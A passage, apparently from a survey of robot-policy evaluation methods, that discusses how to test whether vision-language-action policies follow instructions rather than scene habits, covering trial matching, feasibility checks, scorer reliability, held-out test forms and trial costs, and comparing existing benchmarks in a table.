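- The same instruction also runs in changed scenes, because a lookup policy seems obedient until something moves.
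- Some forms of the test stay out of training, so that an agent cannot learn to pass without following instructions.

Logging the exact instructions each system receives can make an uneven comparison usable. In *ManipScope*, Li and colleagues compared robot policies with two general AI models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 240 matched trials. In 84 of them, the models' instructions were worded differently from the policies'. In two tasks, the models received a whole two-step request at the start, while the policies received one step at a time. Because the researchers had kept the text, they could rescore the 156 trials in which the wording was identical without rerunning any.

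Trials must match in more than the placement of objects. *SCAP* (2026) tests a robot on building tasks with two instructions per layout, such as choosing the red or the wooden base. Between instructions, the researchers reset the scene, the policy's history and its stored actions so that nothing carries over from the earlier instruction. They also randomise the order of the instructions. Time limits must match too. In *InstructMove*, trials with a named target could end once the robot lifted it, but trials without one ran to the full length. This gave the robot more time to lift something when no target was named, so the lift rates are not comparable.

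A scripted oracle can confirm that a task is feasible, but not that the agent has the skill to do it. Zheng and colleagues tested skill by letting a controller take over parts of the task. When objects had swapped places, guiding the gripper to the target raised π0.5's lifting rate from 42.3% to 93.1%, but it still completed only 42.3% of tasks. When the controller also carried the object, completion rose to 68.5%. An evaluator could use the assisted score as a rough ceiling, because a task that a policy fails even with guidance cannot be used to test whether it would follow the instruction.

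One of the endoscopy tests failed the feasibility requirement. The region named in the wrong instruction contained no target, so the robot could not complete the new request. The wrong instruction still clearly changed the robot's behaviour. With it, the robot found the original target in only 2 of 10 trials, compared with 10 of 10 with the right instruction.

Recording what happened instead is easy in a simulator, where a program can check every object. On a real robot, someone has to watch the trials or rely on a model that scores images, and that model may have the same weakness as the policy. *CriticHack* (2026) examined Robometer, a model that scores how well a robot's recorded movements fit an instruction. Robometer gave low scores to drawer-opening trials when the instruction was to pick up a cup, so its scores reflected the kind of task, but they did not reliably reflect which drawer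 the instruction named. *CriticHack* subtracted each trial's score for the wrong drawer from its score for the right one. By this measure, a trial that opened the right drawer outscored one that opened the wrong drawer only 19% of the time, when chance would give 50%.

Scenes should be scored separately because results can differ widely between them. OpenVLA-OFT followed nearly all swapped instructions in the Goal kitchen and almost none in the Object scenes, so an average of about 50% would describe neither. *InstructMove* uses scenes in which the robot needs the instruction text. In those scenes, π0.5 lifted a newly requested object in 53% of trials, compared with 48% for the original one.

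*Rephrase Before You Act* (2026) reports pairs of instructions that have the same goal and differ by only one edit, but produce significantly different success rates for π0 or π0.5. An evaluator who happened to choose the worse wording could mistake a failure caused by that wording for a habit triggered by the scene.

Held-out forms have to differ from the training forms in a way that matters. The policies that learned to hold still on null sentences still acted on requests for missing objects, and a test using only more null sentences would have missed this. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) proposes a way to improve instruction following and tests it on starts and scenes excluded from the added training. *Rephrase Before You Act* finalises its rules for rewriting instructions before using a sealed set of tasks. Zheng and colleagues tuned part of their system on five starts per task and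 tested it on the other 45, which guards against memorised starts but not against tuning to those tasks.

### How existing tests compare

None of the following tests meets all eight requirements.

| Test | What it does well | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Jang and colleagues | Controls the text, matches starts and seeds, records every completed task | One kitchen, where the scene never gives the task away |
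| Fang and colleagues (LIBERO-CF) | Scores the requested and designated tasks separately, by touch and by completion | Some requests may be beyond the policy's skill |
| Guo and colleagues (RoboFollow) | Changes layouts and instructions separately and together, with simple trained skills | Has no separate score for scenes that give the task away |
| *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* | Corrects the text, checks feasibility, rewords requests and moves objects | Relies on hand labels of a sample of trials to show what the robot did instead |
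| Zheng and colleagues | Separates choice from skill, pairs new requests with empty ones | Only 50 pairs per comparison |
| *SCAP* | Resets everything between requests, exchanges objects' positions, uses held-out layouts | Success mixes obedience with skill |

The tests complement each other, and much of the work of combining them would be practical. RoboFollow's four levels are a good framework, covering familiar conditions, changed layouts, newly combined instructions, and both changes together. Adding empty instructions and recording every completed task would fill in an instruction-by-task table at each level. A comparison set of scenes that give the task away would then show how much a scene habit reduces the instruction's effect.

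### Conflicts and costs

Meeting every requirement at once takes many trials. In the Goal kitchen, ten tasks in three wordings plus an empty instruction make 31 inputs. Testing one policy on each input from 20 starts, with three seeds and two layouts, takes 3,720 trials. The LIBERO-CF evaluation in *Beyond Linear Decodability* uses 2,500 trials.

An evaluator can reduce this by drawing the task, wording, start, layout and seed at random for each trial. With 600 independent trials, the margin of error on the effect would be below 0.05. Trials of the same task are not independent, so the actual margin would be somewhat larger. The evaluator would also lose the matched pairs and learn little about any single wording.

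The problem is worse with real robots. *SCAP* runs ten trials for each of two instructions per task. With so few trials, the margin of error on the effect can reach ±0.44, so a robot that follows most of its instructions could be mistaken for one that follows half of them. A reasonable compromise is to run the full design in simulation and use the real robot for a few swaps where the simulated policy clearly follows the instruction or clearly fails to.

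Keeping test forms secret makes it harder for outsiders to check that the test works. If LIBERO-PRO had been secret, its fault might have gone uncorrected, because they could not have compared the code with the task files. The evaluator could publish the software and a sample of the tasks, and keep the remaining tasks private until a new set replaces them.

It is also hard to prove that an agent has a skill without giving it a movement to memorise. The simplest way is to train it on the requested task in the test scene, but a lookup policy would then pass. Training the skill in other scenes avoids this, although a failure could then mean that the skill did not transfer. To check for that, an evaluator could first run the request in the test scene without the habitual object, as Fang and colleagues did, and then put the object back. If the robot fetches the ketchup when the salad dressing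 is absent but fetches the salad dressing when both are there, lack of skill does not explain the failure.
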